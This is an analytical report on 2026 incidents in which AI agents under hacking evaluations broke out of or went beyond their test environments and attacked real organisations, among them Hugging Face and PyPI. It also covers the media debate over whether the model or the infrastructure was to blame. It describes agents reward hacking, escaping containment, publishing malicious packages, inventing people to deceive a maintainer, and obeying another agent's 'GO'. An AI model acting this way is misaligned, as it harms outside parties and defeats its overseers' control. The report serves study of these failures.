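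The agents went to Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. This is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board, so the incident mostly involved agents that had a lot of time for problems they could not solve.

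Many agents already had their flags but had read that the test also checked how an agent obtained the flag. Some kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they thought a stolen flag would not be enough. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

The agents also took instructions from one another. One reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another then posted "GO" on their shared board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Its mistake resembles obeying a prompt injection. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

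OpenAI's training had probably encouraged this behaviour. The company reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents had probed their environment increasingly often as training went on, and were sometimes rewarded for it. The message board and the route to the internet were also open while the model was in training, so a fault in the infrastructure may have helped to create the fault in the model. This makes the two faults harder to separate than they were at Replit.

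On the security side, OpenAI had tested the containment, but the agents combined previously unknown flaws in the package store. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but did not run them on these tests. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The estimate may be slightly generous, because OpenAI had by then used the incident to improve its monitoring.

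OpenAI also created an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that this propensity "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to its tools, and a *system prompt* contains the developer's standing instructions. The result is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but the figure is rough. In its technical report, OpenAI gives the same figure for ChatGPT in one place, but elsewhere describes a similar drop as preliminary and attributes it to the settings for Codex, its coding agent. The drop is also relative. If half of all runs had previously attacked infrastructure, a hundredfold reduction would still leave one in 200 doing so. The result also concerns only the models' behaviour, and better instructions would not have repaired the package store.

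METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside view of how the agents behaved. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research produced it after six days at OpenAI. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the missed warnings in May and June.

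### Anthropic's first account

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic started the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and published the results a week later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in 141,006 runs.

All three happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for developers. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open, and neither company had noticed.

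- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that had the same name as a real one. In four separate runs it attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for software written in Python, expecting its fictional target to install it. Fifteen real systems ran the package before PyPI removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
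- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", although it acknowledged that the distinction was not perfectly sharp. OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape, whereas Claude had gone through an open path. Claude had also been told, falsely, that it was offline, which gave it some reason to think that a website it could reach was part of the exercise, particularly when the website had the target's name.

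But some facts in the same post didn't fit this judgement. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real system, and continued every time. A network error can explain how it reached a real company, but not why it continued. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the package to the real internet would be "NOT okay", and then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic did say that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

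The total of 141,006 counts runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The three incidents involved six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, which makes attacks on real companies look extremely rare. But the total doesn't show how many times a model came across a real target, so the share of those encounters that ended in an attack could be much higher.

### Why Anthropic changed its classification

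Anthropic had moved away from its first judgement by 31 August, when it described the incidents in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) as a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems. It published a fuller assessment in early September and corrected two details on 10 September.

In that assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the command to quit failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times, yet it also broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar severity.

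Anthropic named the two alignment problems *biased reasoning* and *recklessness*. A model reasons in a biased way when it interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. It is reckless when it keeps trying to complete its task even though this could cause harm.

Anthropic also retracted part of its July argument. It had said that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, and its evidence was that Claude had repeatedly written this in its chain of thought. Anthropic now thought it had relied too much on the models' statements about their own beliefs. The same caution applies to the Replit agent's claim that it had "panicked".

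As one check, Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time. They judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified only about 1% as real. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but interpreted them differently during an attack. When questioned, it acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note.

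### The resampling experiments

A more direct way to test whether a belief caused an action is to change the belief and see whether the action changes. Anthropic did this by *resampling*. Researchers cut off a saved transcript just before a harmful step, edited the evidence the model saw, and let it continue from there many times. If Mythos 5 attacked PyPI only because it thought PyPI was simulated, signs that PyPI was real should have made it attack less often.

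When Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of continuations. With extra evidence of a real system, that rose to 88%. But it acted outside the test environment in around 45% of continuations, whatever evidence it saw.

Mythos 5 changed its behaviour when the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet. After that, it never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do it. So its belief mattered to some extent, but it was prepared to act even when it had strong reasons to suspect that the target was real, which is much harder to excuse than an honest mistake about a simulation.

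Mythos 5 also tended to continue what it was already doing. When the researchers reminded it to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% if it had taken three turns since the reminder.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew the company was real but thought the organisers had arranged for it to take part. Further evidence that the company was real did not change the model's behaviour. A notice forbidding access cut the share of continuations in which it engaged with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. In this case, Anthropic's failure to specify which systems were off limits was a substantial part of the problem. When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 who had authorised the attack on a real company's system, it always conceded that nobody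 had, but it had almost never raised the question itself.

The resampling also weakened one of the more hopeful findings in the July account. Anthropic had pointed out that its newest model, the research model, was the one that stopped when it recognised a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. But Anthropic couldn't tell whether the chances were independent, and if they weren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

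These percentages are approximate. An edited transcript can't exactly reproduce the original test, and a model that starts halfway through an attack may continue because the attack is already under way. Anthropic also used other AI models to classify most of the outputs, so it trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate. It looked for hidden doubts in the models' internal activity too, but considered that evidence weak.

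Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it identified a decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had trained two versions of the model, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. Employees found the other version more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

### Repeating the situation with newer models

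Anthropic next built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as publishing a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs respectively.

The newer models did clearly better than Mythos 5, but not better than all of their predecessors. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company during tests in April or later, scored 22%, and Opus 4.6 scored 21%. Mythos 5 seems to have been unusually bad. In a second set of simulations, which involved ordinary software and data tasks rather than hacking, the newer models did better than every older one. Mythos 5 tried to get out of its test environment in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1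 in almost none.

The 82% figure is not the chance that Mythos 5 would attack someone in normal use. The automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often people give models impossible tasks with unclear limits. Also, in every run with a severely harmful action, the model had expressed the correct belief that at least part of the situation was fake. The replication therefore can't fully distinguish a model that is careless about real people from one that has noticed that no real people are involved, a problem no simulation can entirely avoid.

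Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. This supports OpenAI's view that rewarding agents for cheating in training can lead to attacks on outsiders, although the simulated break-in was deliberately easy and the model was not OpenAI's.

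### The UK tests, where internet access was intended

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In late July it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave them open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in ten of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

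AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems and ended every run within an hour. The institute found no evidence that the actions had caused harm, but thought that several had come close.

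Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's. That is 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These rates are not good estimates of how the models would behave elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Most of the actions also belonged to one connected effort by a single agent.

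AISI accepted part of the blame. In several runs, an error in the task instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond its task. The institute had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and its monitoring was not designed to watch the tests as they ran. But correcting the instructions would not have prevented all the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had all the information they needed to solve the task properly.

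The agents did not escape from AISI's test environment or try to break into its other systems, and the institute can't say how far they understood that their actions were real. These runs are still useful evidence about Anthropic's incidents because Mythos 5 targeted outsiders even though Irregular's misconfiguration played no part in the runs.

### What is known about Meta

Much less is public about the Meta case. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann reported for The Information that a Meta model had broken into another company and changed its internal systems. Unnamed sources identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). In a statement quoted in Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*, Meta said that Irregular had misconfigured the test, which gave the model internet access.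 Meta said the model then exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service.

CyberInsider reported in *Meta says AI model hacked third-party company during cyber testing* that Meta had neither named the company nor officially confirmed which model was involved. However, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) attributed the attack to Muse Spark 1.1 in a letter to Meta on 7 August, citing a disclosure by Meta two days earlier.

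Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the previous week, and denied that the model had escaped from a sandbox. That issue explains how the model got online, but not why it attacked a real company. None of these accounts establishes what Meta's prompt said, what the model changed, or whether it recognised that its target was real. Irregular's comparison became less reassuring at the end of August, when Anthropic attributed its own incidents partly to alignment problems.

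### Applying the but-for test

The but-for test gives a clear answer for OpenAI and Anthropic, but not for AISI or Meta.

| Disclosure | If the model had kept to its task | If the infrastructure had confined it to the test | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No intrusion at Hugging Face | No intrusion | Mixed |
| Anthropic | No attacks on real companies | No attacks | Mixed |
| UK AI Security Institute | No unsanctioned actions | No unsanctioned actions, but AISI had intended to allow internet access | Model failure, or mixed if that access was excessive |
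| Meta | Undetermined, because what the model was told and knew is not public | No intrusion | Infrastructure failure at least; the model's part is undetermined |

Whether the infrastructure was at fault in the UK case depends on what counts as a fault. AISI's network worked as AISI intended, so it was not misconfigured. But granting too much access can be an infrastructure failure even when it is deliberate, as when the furniture company gave its assistant the whole customer table. AISI gave two reasons for the agents' open internet access: they needed to download tools, and the test was meant to reproduce a human attacker's conditions. Downloading tools alone would have required far less access, but reproducing an attacker's conditions made open access part of the test's design. AISI has since decided to restrict access more tightly.

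OpenAI's case shows why the containment has to be repaired as a whole. The company fixed the flaws it knew of in early July, and the agents found others almost immediately. If it had also fixed the flaw they used next, they might well have found another. Someone who applied the test to one flaw at a time could wrongly conclude that the containment had not mattered.

The table leaves out the filters that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had switched off. Anthropic found that its customer filters would have blocked the three incidents it first reported, and OpenAI concluded much the same about its own filters. But a hacking test with those filters on would not measure how well the model can hack. Switching them off was reasonable, provided that something else kept the models away from real targets.

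In September Anthropic said that isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented its incidents, and also that its models were at fault. Both claims can be true because the attacks, like the furniture company's leak, required two faults. Isolation would have kept the models away from real companies, but they would have been just as willing to attack one, and Anthropic probably wouldn't have found out. The but-for test can't settle which kind of failure the incidents were "closer to", the question raised in the July account, because both faults were necessary.

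It was still sensible for Anthropic to start with isolation. In its simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. An isolated network would have stopped every attack on an outside system, but only if the isolation held, and OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated tests.

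## Why the coverage merged the two: the 2026 dispute over "rogue AI"

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The next day, Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026), written for the German broadcaster DW, presented the break-in as model misbehaviour. TechCrunch's *How an OpenAI’s human mistake led to the AI-powered hack* (2026), published the same day, attributed it to an error in setting up the test environment.

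More versions followed on 23 July. The Associated Press published *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026), while the headline of Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) suggested an accident. In early August the news site Axios covered OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests together in *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*. That week the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported its own incidents, which Scientific American covered in *AI agents went rogue again*. Later coverage of Hugging Face turned to the people in charge, with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) in August. In September Bolt (2026) told readers of the conservative site Townhall that the cause was human error, in *New Report Alleges That OpenAI's Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a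 Human Failure*.

| Date (2026) | Source | Event | Wording | Cause it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Fatimah | Hugging Face | "went rogue" | The model |
| 22 July | TechCrunch | Hugging Face | "human mistake" | The test environment |
| 23 July | Ortutay and colleagues | Hugging Face | "rogue", "broke free" | The model, which overcame a barrier |
| 23 July | Claims Journal | Hugging Face | "by Mistake" | An accident, but it is unclear whose |
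| Early August | Axios | OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests | "leaving the door wide open" | The infrastructure |
| Early August | Scientific American | AISI's tests | "went rogue again" | The model |
| 26 August | Axios | Hugging Face | "saw warning signs" | Supervision |
| 18 September | Bolt | Hugging Face | "Actually a Human Failure" | People at OpenAI |

The articles were often more careful than their headlines. Ortutay and colleagues mentioned that people at OpenAI had chosen to turn off some safeguards. Scientific American quoted an expert who objected to the phrase "going rogue", and Axios explained that the models had attacked real systems while trying to complete their tests. The headlines gave only one cause at a time, and that cause changed from week to week.

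These examples are hand-picked, so they show the range of causes that headlines implied but not which was most common. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, an essay critical of the coverage, mentions "hundreds of breathless headlines" about rogue AI, which is an impression rather than a count. To measure how often journalists mislabel causes, someone would have to sample stories systematically, compare the cause reported in each with what investigators later established, and decide in advance how to score mixed failures. None of the critics discussed here did this. The explanations below can therefore account for particular headlines, but they don't establish how common the problem is.

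### A few documents, mostly from the companies

Reporters had very little information at first. On 22 July Willison listed three documents that helped explain the attack, including a May paper about the ExploitGym test and Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. A week after the disclosure, Forlini (2026) contrasted the two companies' openness in her headline, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

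The range of sources had hardly widened by November. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that nearly everything known about the incident came from four sources. Two came from OpenAI, its technical report and a talk by its researchers at the Black Hat security conference. The others were Hugging Face's blog post and the report by METR and Redwood Research.

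Of the four reports, only METR and Redwood's came from outside the two companies, and it did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went, or whether OpenAI had investigated it properly. CrowdStrike, a security company, advised OpenAI on those subjects, but OpenAI wrote the published account. The public has an outside assessment of how the agents behaved but relies mostly on OpenAI's account of what happened to its infrastructure, so even a careful reporter would find it easier to write about the models.

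Journalists did find out some things for themselves. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, and notes that OpenAI disclosed intrusions into several more services after further reporting by Reuters. This reporting showed when OpenAI knew and how far the intrusions extended, but not why the agents had attacked.

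DW and TechCrunch published opposite headlines on the same day, when both had little to go on, so a shortage of documents can't fully explain the confusion. The shortage probably made it easier for them to contradict each other, since few established facts ruled out either version. DW's headline also attributed "went rogue" to OpenAI, although the words Fatimah quoted from its chief executive, Sam Altman, were "a significant security incident". The paraphrase replaced a phrase that suggests an infrastructure problem with one that suggests a misbehaving model.

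### Headlines in a day, causes in five weeks

OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after the disclosure, and its explanation had changed in the meantime. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* states that the company first understood the event "primarily as a security issue" and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A reporter who quoted OpenAI accurately in July could therefore have given a cause that OpenAI considered incomplete by September.

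Some outlets changed their emphasis. On the day of the technical report, Axios led with the warnings OpenAI had missed, and two days later IANS published *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). But in September, Bolt still called the event "OpenAI's Rogue-AI Attack" in a headline, while reporting that it had not been one.

*OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, carries the date of the disclosure. Its explanation, which was written by software, attributes the attack to the AI system's "malfunction during testing". "Malfunction" would better describe a crashed program than agents that spent days looking for test answers.

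Early labels can also blame infrastructure too much. When Axios wrote about humans leaving the door open, it relied on Anthropic's first account, which said a "misunderstanding" with an outside evaluator had given the models internet access. Anthropic later added two alignment problems to its explanation. Someone who remembered only the August headline would still think the internet access was Anthropic's whole problem.

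Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such revisions are a good sign if companies date them, because readers can see what changed and why. His example is OpenAI's later statement that incidents involving AISI and the evaluator Irregular were separate from the attack on Hugging Face. This helps readers who return to the page, but most people who read a headline in July probably never did.

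### What "rogue", "escape" and "breach" assume

Reporters can also imply a cause without meaning to, because some common words, such as "rogue", imply one. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, takes "rogue" to mean that an agent independently decided to do something prohibited. He was writing about OpenAI agents that had accessed Australian and US government databases after struggling with ordinary research tasks. In his view, nothing known about those cases suggested that OpenAI had forbidden the agents to hack.

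The agents that attacked Hugging Face come closer to meeting his definition. OpenAI had cut the test off from the internet and said that "no human directed" the agents' actions. One agent noted the limit on its task in its chain of thought: "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF." AISI's tests allowed internet access, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, so it is less clear that those agents broke a rule. Scientific American's phrase "rogue again" described both events the same way.

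Higgins also makes the stronger claim that AI cannot take independent actions at all. If so, no agent could ever be rogue, even if it did something it had been clearly forbidden to do. But in a more ordinary sense, an action is independent if no person chose or approved the individual steps. In WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Colin Shea-Blymyer of the think tank CSET said the attack showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model used for hacking. That could be true whether or not the model has anything like intentions.

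A model can only "escape" by overcoming a barrier. OpenAI's agents did, but Anthropic's and Meta's models used internet access that someone had left on by accident, and AISI had provided such access on purpose. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped these incidents together although different things had gone wrong. He thought their common feature was that nobody was monitoring the tests properly.

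"Breach" normally means that a defence failed, but it doesn't identify whose defence or what got through. It could describe the agents' route out of OpenAI, their route into Hugging Face, or DeepSeek's open database, which had no password. "By mistake" leaves unclear who made the mistake. OpenAI mistakenly let the agents reach Hugging Face, but the agents chose it deliberately because they inferred that it might hold the answers to their test.

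Headline writers can avoid these problems without much more space. "AI agents attack outside company after test containment fails" names both faults and leaves open which mattered more. At nine words, it is one word shorter than the first sentence of the AP's headline.

### Who gains from each label

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay and colleagues that when OpenAI describes its models as dangerous, investors take it to mean that they are powerful. OpenAI was preparing to go public at the time. The suspicion that OpenAI was seeking publicity was common enough to produce headlines such as Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. InfoQ's *Swarm of OpenAI Agents Exploit Artifactory Zero-Day to Escape Sandbox* reported that some commentators thought "rogue AI" was marketing.

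If the disclosure was a stunt, it disrupted OpenAI's own work. The company wrote in August that it had paused some training to improve security and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. A company can also gain by blaming the infrastructure, as Amazon did when it attributed Kiro's deletion of an environment to a misconfigured role. Customers may feel safer with a good product that someone set up badly than with one that makes bad decisions.

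Security companies benefit when the problem is a badly protected test. Axios's article on the open door quoted Ram Varadarajan, head of the security firm Acalvio, who said that when testing depends on the environment holding, "the environment itself becomes the vulnerability, not the model". It ended by noting a growing market of start-ups that secure AI test environments. WeLiveSecurity, the site of the security company ESET, also called the incident a human failure to control the agents rather than simply the work of a rogue one.

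People who want AI development to stop care most about what the model did. Nate Soares, who directs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the AP that the hack was a "warning shot" and a reason not to make models smarter. He had already argued for that position in a book the year before. OpenAI used the same phrase in August but concluded that safeguards had to stay ahead of the models' abilities and that companies should slow down when safeguards fell behind.

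Prosecutors need somebody to hold responsible, and a model can't be a defendant. Nguyen and colleagues list several official inquiries, including investigations that the attorneys general of Alabama and Montana both announced as responses to a "data breach". That label is more useful to a prosecutor than "misalignment" because companies already have legal duties about data breaches.

These interests explain why a source would offer a particular label, but they don't show that the label is wrong or that a reporter adopted it for the source's benefit. They also conflict, sometimes within the same company, so they better explain why the headlines contradicted each other than why any one description prevailed.

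### When one cause is only part of the answer

Some of the merging was accurate. The attack on Hugging Face was a failure of both the model and the containment, so a headline that blamed only one would have been incomplete. This doesn't excuse the coverage of McDonald's hiring site, where the bot had nothing to do with the leak, or coverage that treated separate events as one, which was Martin's complaint.

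The phrase "human failure" complicates matters further, because people make decisions about models as well as infrastructure. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, which sorts incidents by how the harm came about, treats "AI failures" and "failures of human oversight" as separate categories of unintentional harm. It warns that relying only on fixes to models could neglect poor oversight and problems that arise in deployment. The Hugging Face incident involved failures of both the AI and oversight. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made a similar point in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, writing that the failure of supervision came "on top of the misalignment and infrastructure failures".

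An incident can therefore involve both a rogue AI and a human failure, which Bolt treats as alternatives. If a manager lets a test continue after an alert, that decision may allow a misaligned model to reach a real company. Most of the serious disagreement since July has been about whether investigators and engineers should start from the model's misalignment or the human decision.

### The case for starting with management

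In a report for Princeton University, Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to start with the company. They describe the incident in terms of *AI model hazards*, meaning conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. They object to the word "misaligned" as much as to "rogue". They argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions, and that investigators who start with the model's behaviour risk treating an ordinary management failure as a new and mysterious problem.

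Their evidence is a 64-day sequence, from 26 May, when an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission, to 29 July, when the company found the last copy of the model still running. Much of it concerns warnings OpenAI missed before the attack, but the company was also slow to act afterwards. It confirmed its agents' involvement on 20 July but shut down the research models only on 23 July and stopped training and inference only on 25 July. An investigator can ask who made those decisions without having a theory of why the agents attacked.

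An investigator's starting point also affects what evidence they collect. Someone explaining the agents' behaviour would ask for their instructions and chains of thought, while someone explaining why the tests resumed on 7 July would ask for staff messages and the rules on who could stop a run. A company could release a great deal of the first kind of evidence while keeping the second private. Mowshowitz, who is on the opposite side of the debate, complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI's report contained essentially none of its employees' reasoning and almost none of the models' either.

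But the argument is weaker against the word "misaligned", because misalignment also results partly from management decisions. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their environment, and Anthropic chose to release the version of Mythos 5 trained without exercises in accepting that a task was impossible. An investigator who refused to ask why the models behaved as they did would miss both decisions.

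The companies' changing accounts also count against the theory that misalignment is their preferred excuse. OpenAI first treated its incident mainly as a security problem, and Anthropic first called its own incidents closer to an operational failure. Both later gave misalignment more weight. Nguyen and colleagues could reply that the companies changed their emphasis under pressure, since 15 state attorneys general had written to OpenAI for more details earlier in August. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits the companies' explanation that they had learned more.

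Nguyen and colleagues also write that there is no evidence the agents were uncontrollable. OpenAI did eventually stop them, which supports this claim. But the agents got back onto the internet a day after OpenAI resumed testing with a repaired package store, so controlling them required more than fixing the known flaws.

Porcaro's proposal would make the labels matter less in court. He would treat advanced AI as an *ultrahazardous activity*, a category in American law that has traditionally covered work such as blasting. Anyone who does such work generally has to pay for the harm it causes, even if they were careful. Under that rule, OpenAI could not avoid paying Hugging Face by showing that the model was to blame, though engineers would still need to know what to repair.

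### The case that basic controls were missing

Many security practitioners thought the incident was less mysterious than the headlines suggested. Junade Ali, a cybersecurity expert quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had given a hacking agent indirect access to the internet. Andrew Chipman of the security firm ProCircular was harsher. Newstex's *From simulation to reality* quotes him as saying that OpenAI did not appear to have taken "any basic measures" to isolate the model, and that the test should have been physically separate from the public internet.

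Chipman went too far, because OpenAI had tested its containment and the agents got through by combining previously unknown flaws. But physical separation would have made those flaws much less useful. The package store was a route out only because it had its own internet connection. OpenAI could have copied the necessary packages onto an isolated machine beforehand, though this would have been less convenient.

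The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written for network defenders, drew lessons it called "older than the headline", including isolating any system that runs untrusted code, limiting what each account can do and replacing credentials often. It saw only the attacker's speed and autonomy as new. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* made the same point about limiting permissions, and distinguished OpenAI's incident, in which a model found a new way out, from Anthropic's, in which a misconfiguration had left one open. But its claim that Anthropic's model mistook real systems for part of the exercise now looks too simple, because Anthropic's later experiments showed that Mythos 5 often went ahead even when it suspected the target was real.

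Other practitioners told Axios that such escapes were not new. In *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, described a prototype that his co-founder ran on a home network in 2019. The prototype found the control page for a sound card, looked up the default password online and logged in. A misconfigured firewall then let it leave the home network and scan other systems. Antani accused the big AI companies of "fear-mongering".

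Evan Peña of Armadin, another security start-up, called one agent "relentless". He had seen it try to break out of its virtual machine during a simple capture-the-flag exercise because the flag might be on the system outside.

These stories are good evidence that OpenAI should have expected trouble, which makes its missing precautions harder to excuse, but they are weaker evidence that the fault lay only in the containment. Armadin's team responded partly by giving its agent rules of engagement and more context, so that it would not try to break out or constantly look for flags. The team was therefore trying to change the agent's behaviour as well as what it could reach. If agents have been doing this since 2019, the tendency has persisted through seven years of progress in AI, which is a reason for concern.

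### Why an open door does not explain the attack

Alignment researchers reply that a missing barrier explains how a model reached a real company but not why it attacked one. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, told Scientific American that agents had repeatedly chosen methods their operators had not authorised when those seemed useful. Models from several developers had behaved similarly, which suggested to him that the behaviour was not a quirk of one company's training. He also argued that developers have enormous financial incentives to prevent it, "and they still can't do it".

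The best evidence for this reply is that some agents refused. They had read the same message board as the attackers and could have used what was on it. One wrote that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Their refusal shows that something besides access affected what the agents did, although the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the agents had different tasks and arrived at different times.

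Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, disagrees with the emphasis. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. She considers this reward hacking, an old problem in machine learning. People built the agents to find weaknesses in software and put them in flawed or permissive environments. Mitchell thinks talk of AI going rogue hides those decisions, and that the more immediate danger comes from people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm.

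This disagreement is partly about words, since OpenAI lists reward hacking first among the four kinds of misalignment it found. But it is mainly about whether "what it was asked" includes limits that everyone would take for granted. If a landlord hires a locksmith to test the locks in one building and he breaks into the building next door, he has not done what he was asked. OpenAI's agents had a target, and at least one of them recognised that Hugging Face was not that target.

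A more practical disagreement concerns the future. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* argues that if models keep improving, better infrastructure and safeguards "will not be enough", and that companies must change how they train models but do not know how. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts several of the sceptics' points, including that AIs have cheated on tests for years, but considers it a mistake to play down a misaligned AI going rogue. A security practitioner could accept all of this and still repair the network first, because that can be done now.

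OpenAI has tightened its oversight and is changing how it trains its models. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It expects staff to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from other agents. Mowshowitz was not satisfied, because he thought OpenAI still saw the problem as mostly prosaic and worried too little about its models. OpenAI has also been criticised for blaming its models too much.

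### Whether safety can belong to a model

Everyone in this dispute who blames a model assumes that safety can be a property of a model. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had challenged that assumption in a March 2024 essay, which influenced the later argument about management. Nguyen and colleagues cite it, and one of those colleagues, Mihir Kshirsagar, had commented on a draft of the essay.

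In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on facts outside it, which the model can't see. For example, a phishing email might tell its recipient to open an attachment before an urgent deadline. The text could have come from a real colleague, and the harmful part is in the attachment. A model that writes only the text can't tell a phishing email from a real one, so the only way to make it refuse all phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails. They compare this to trying to build "a computer that can't be used for bad things".

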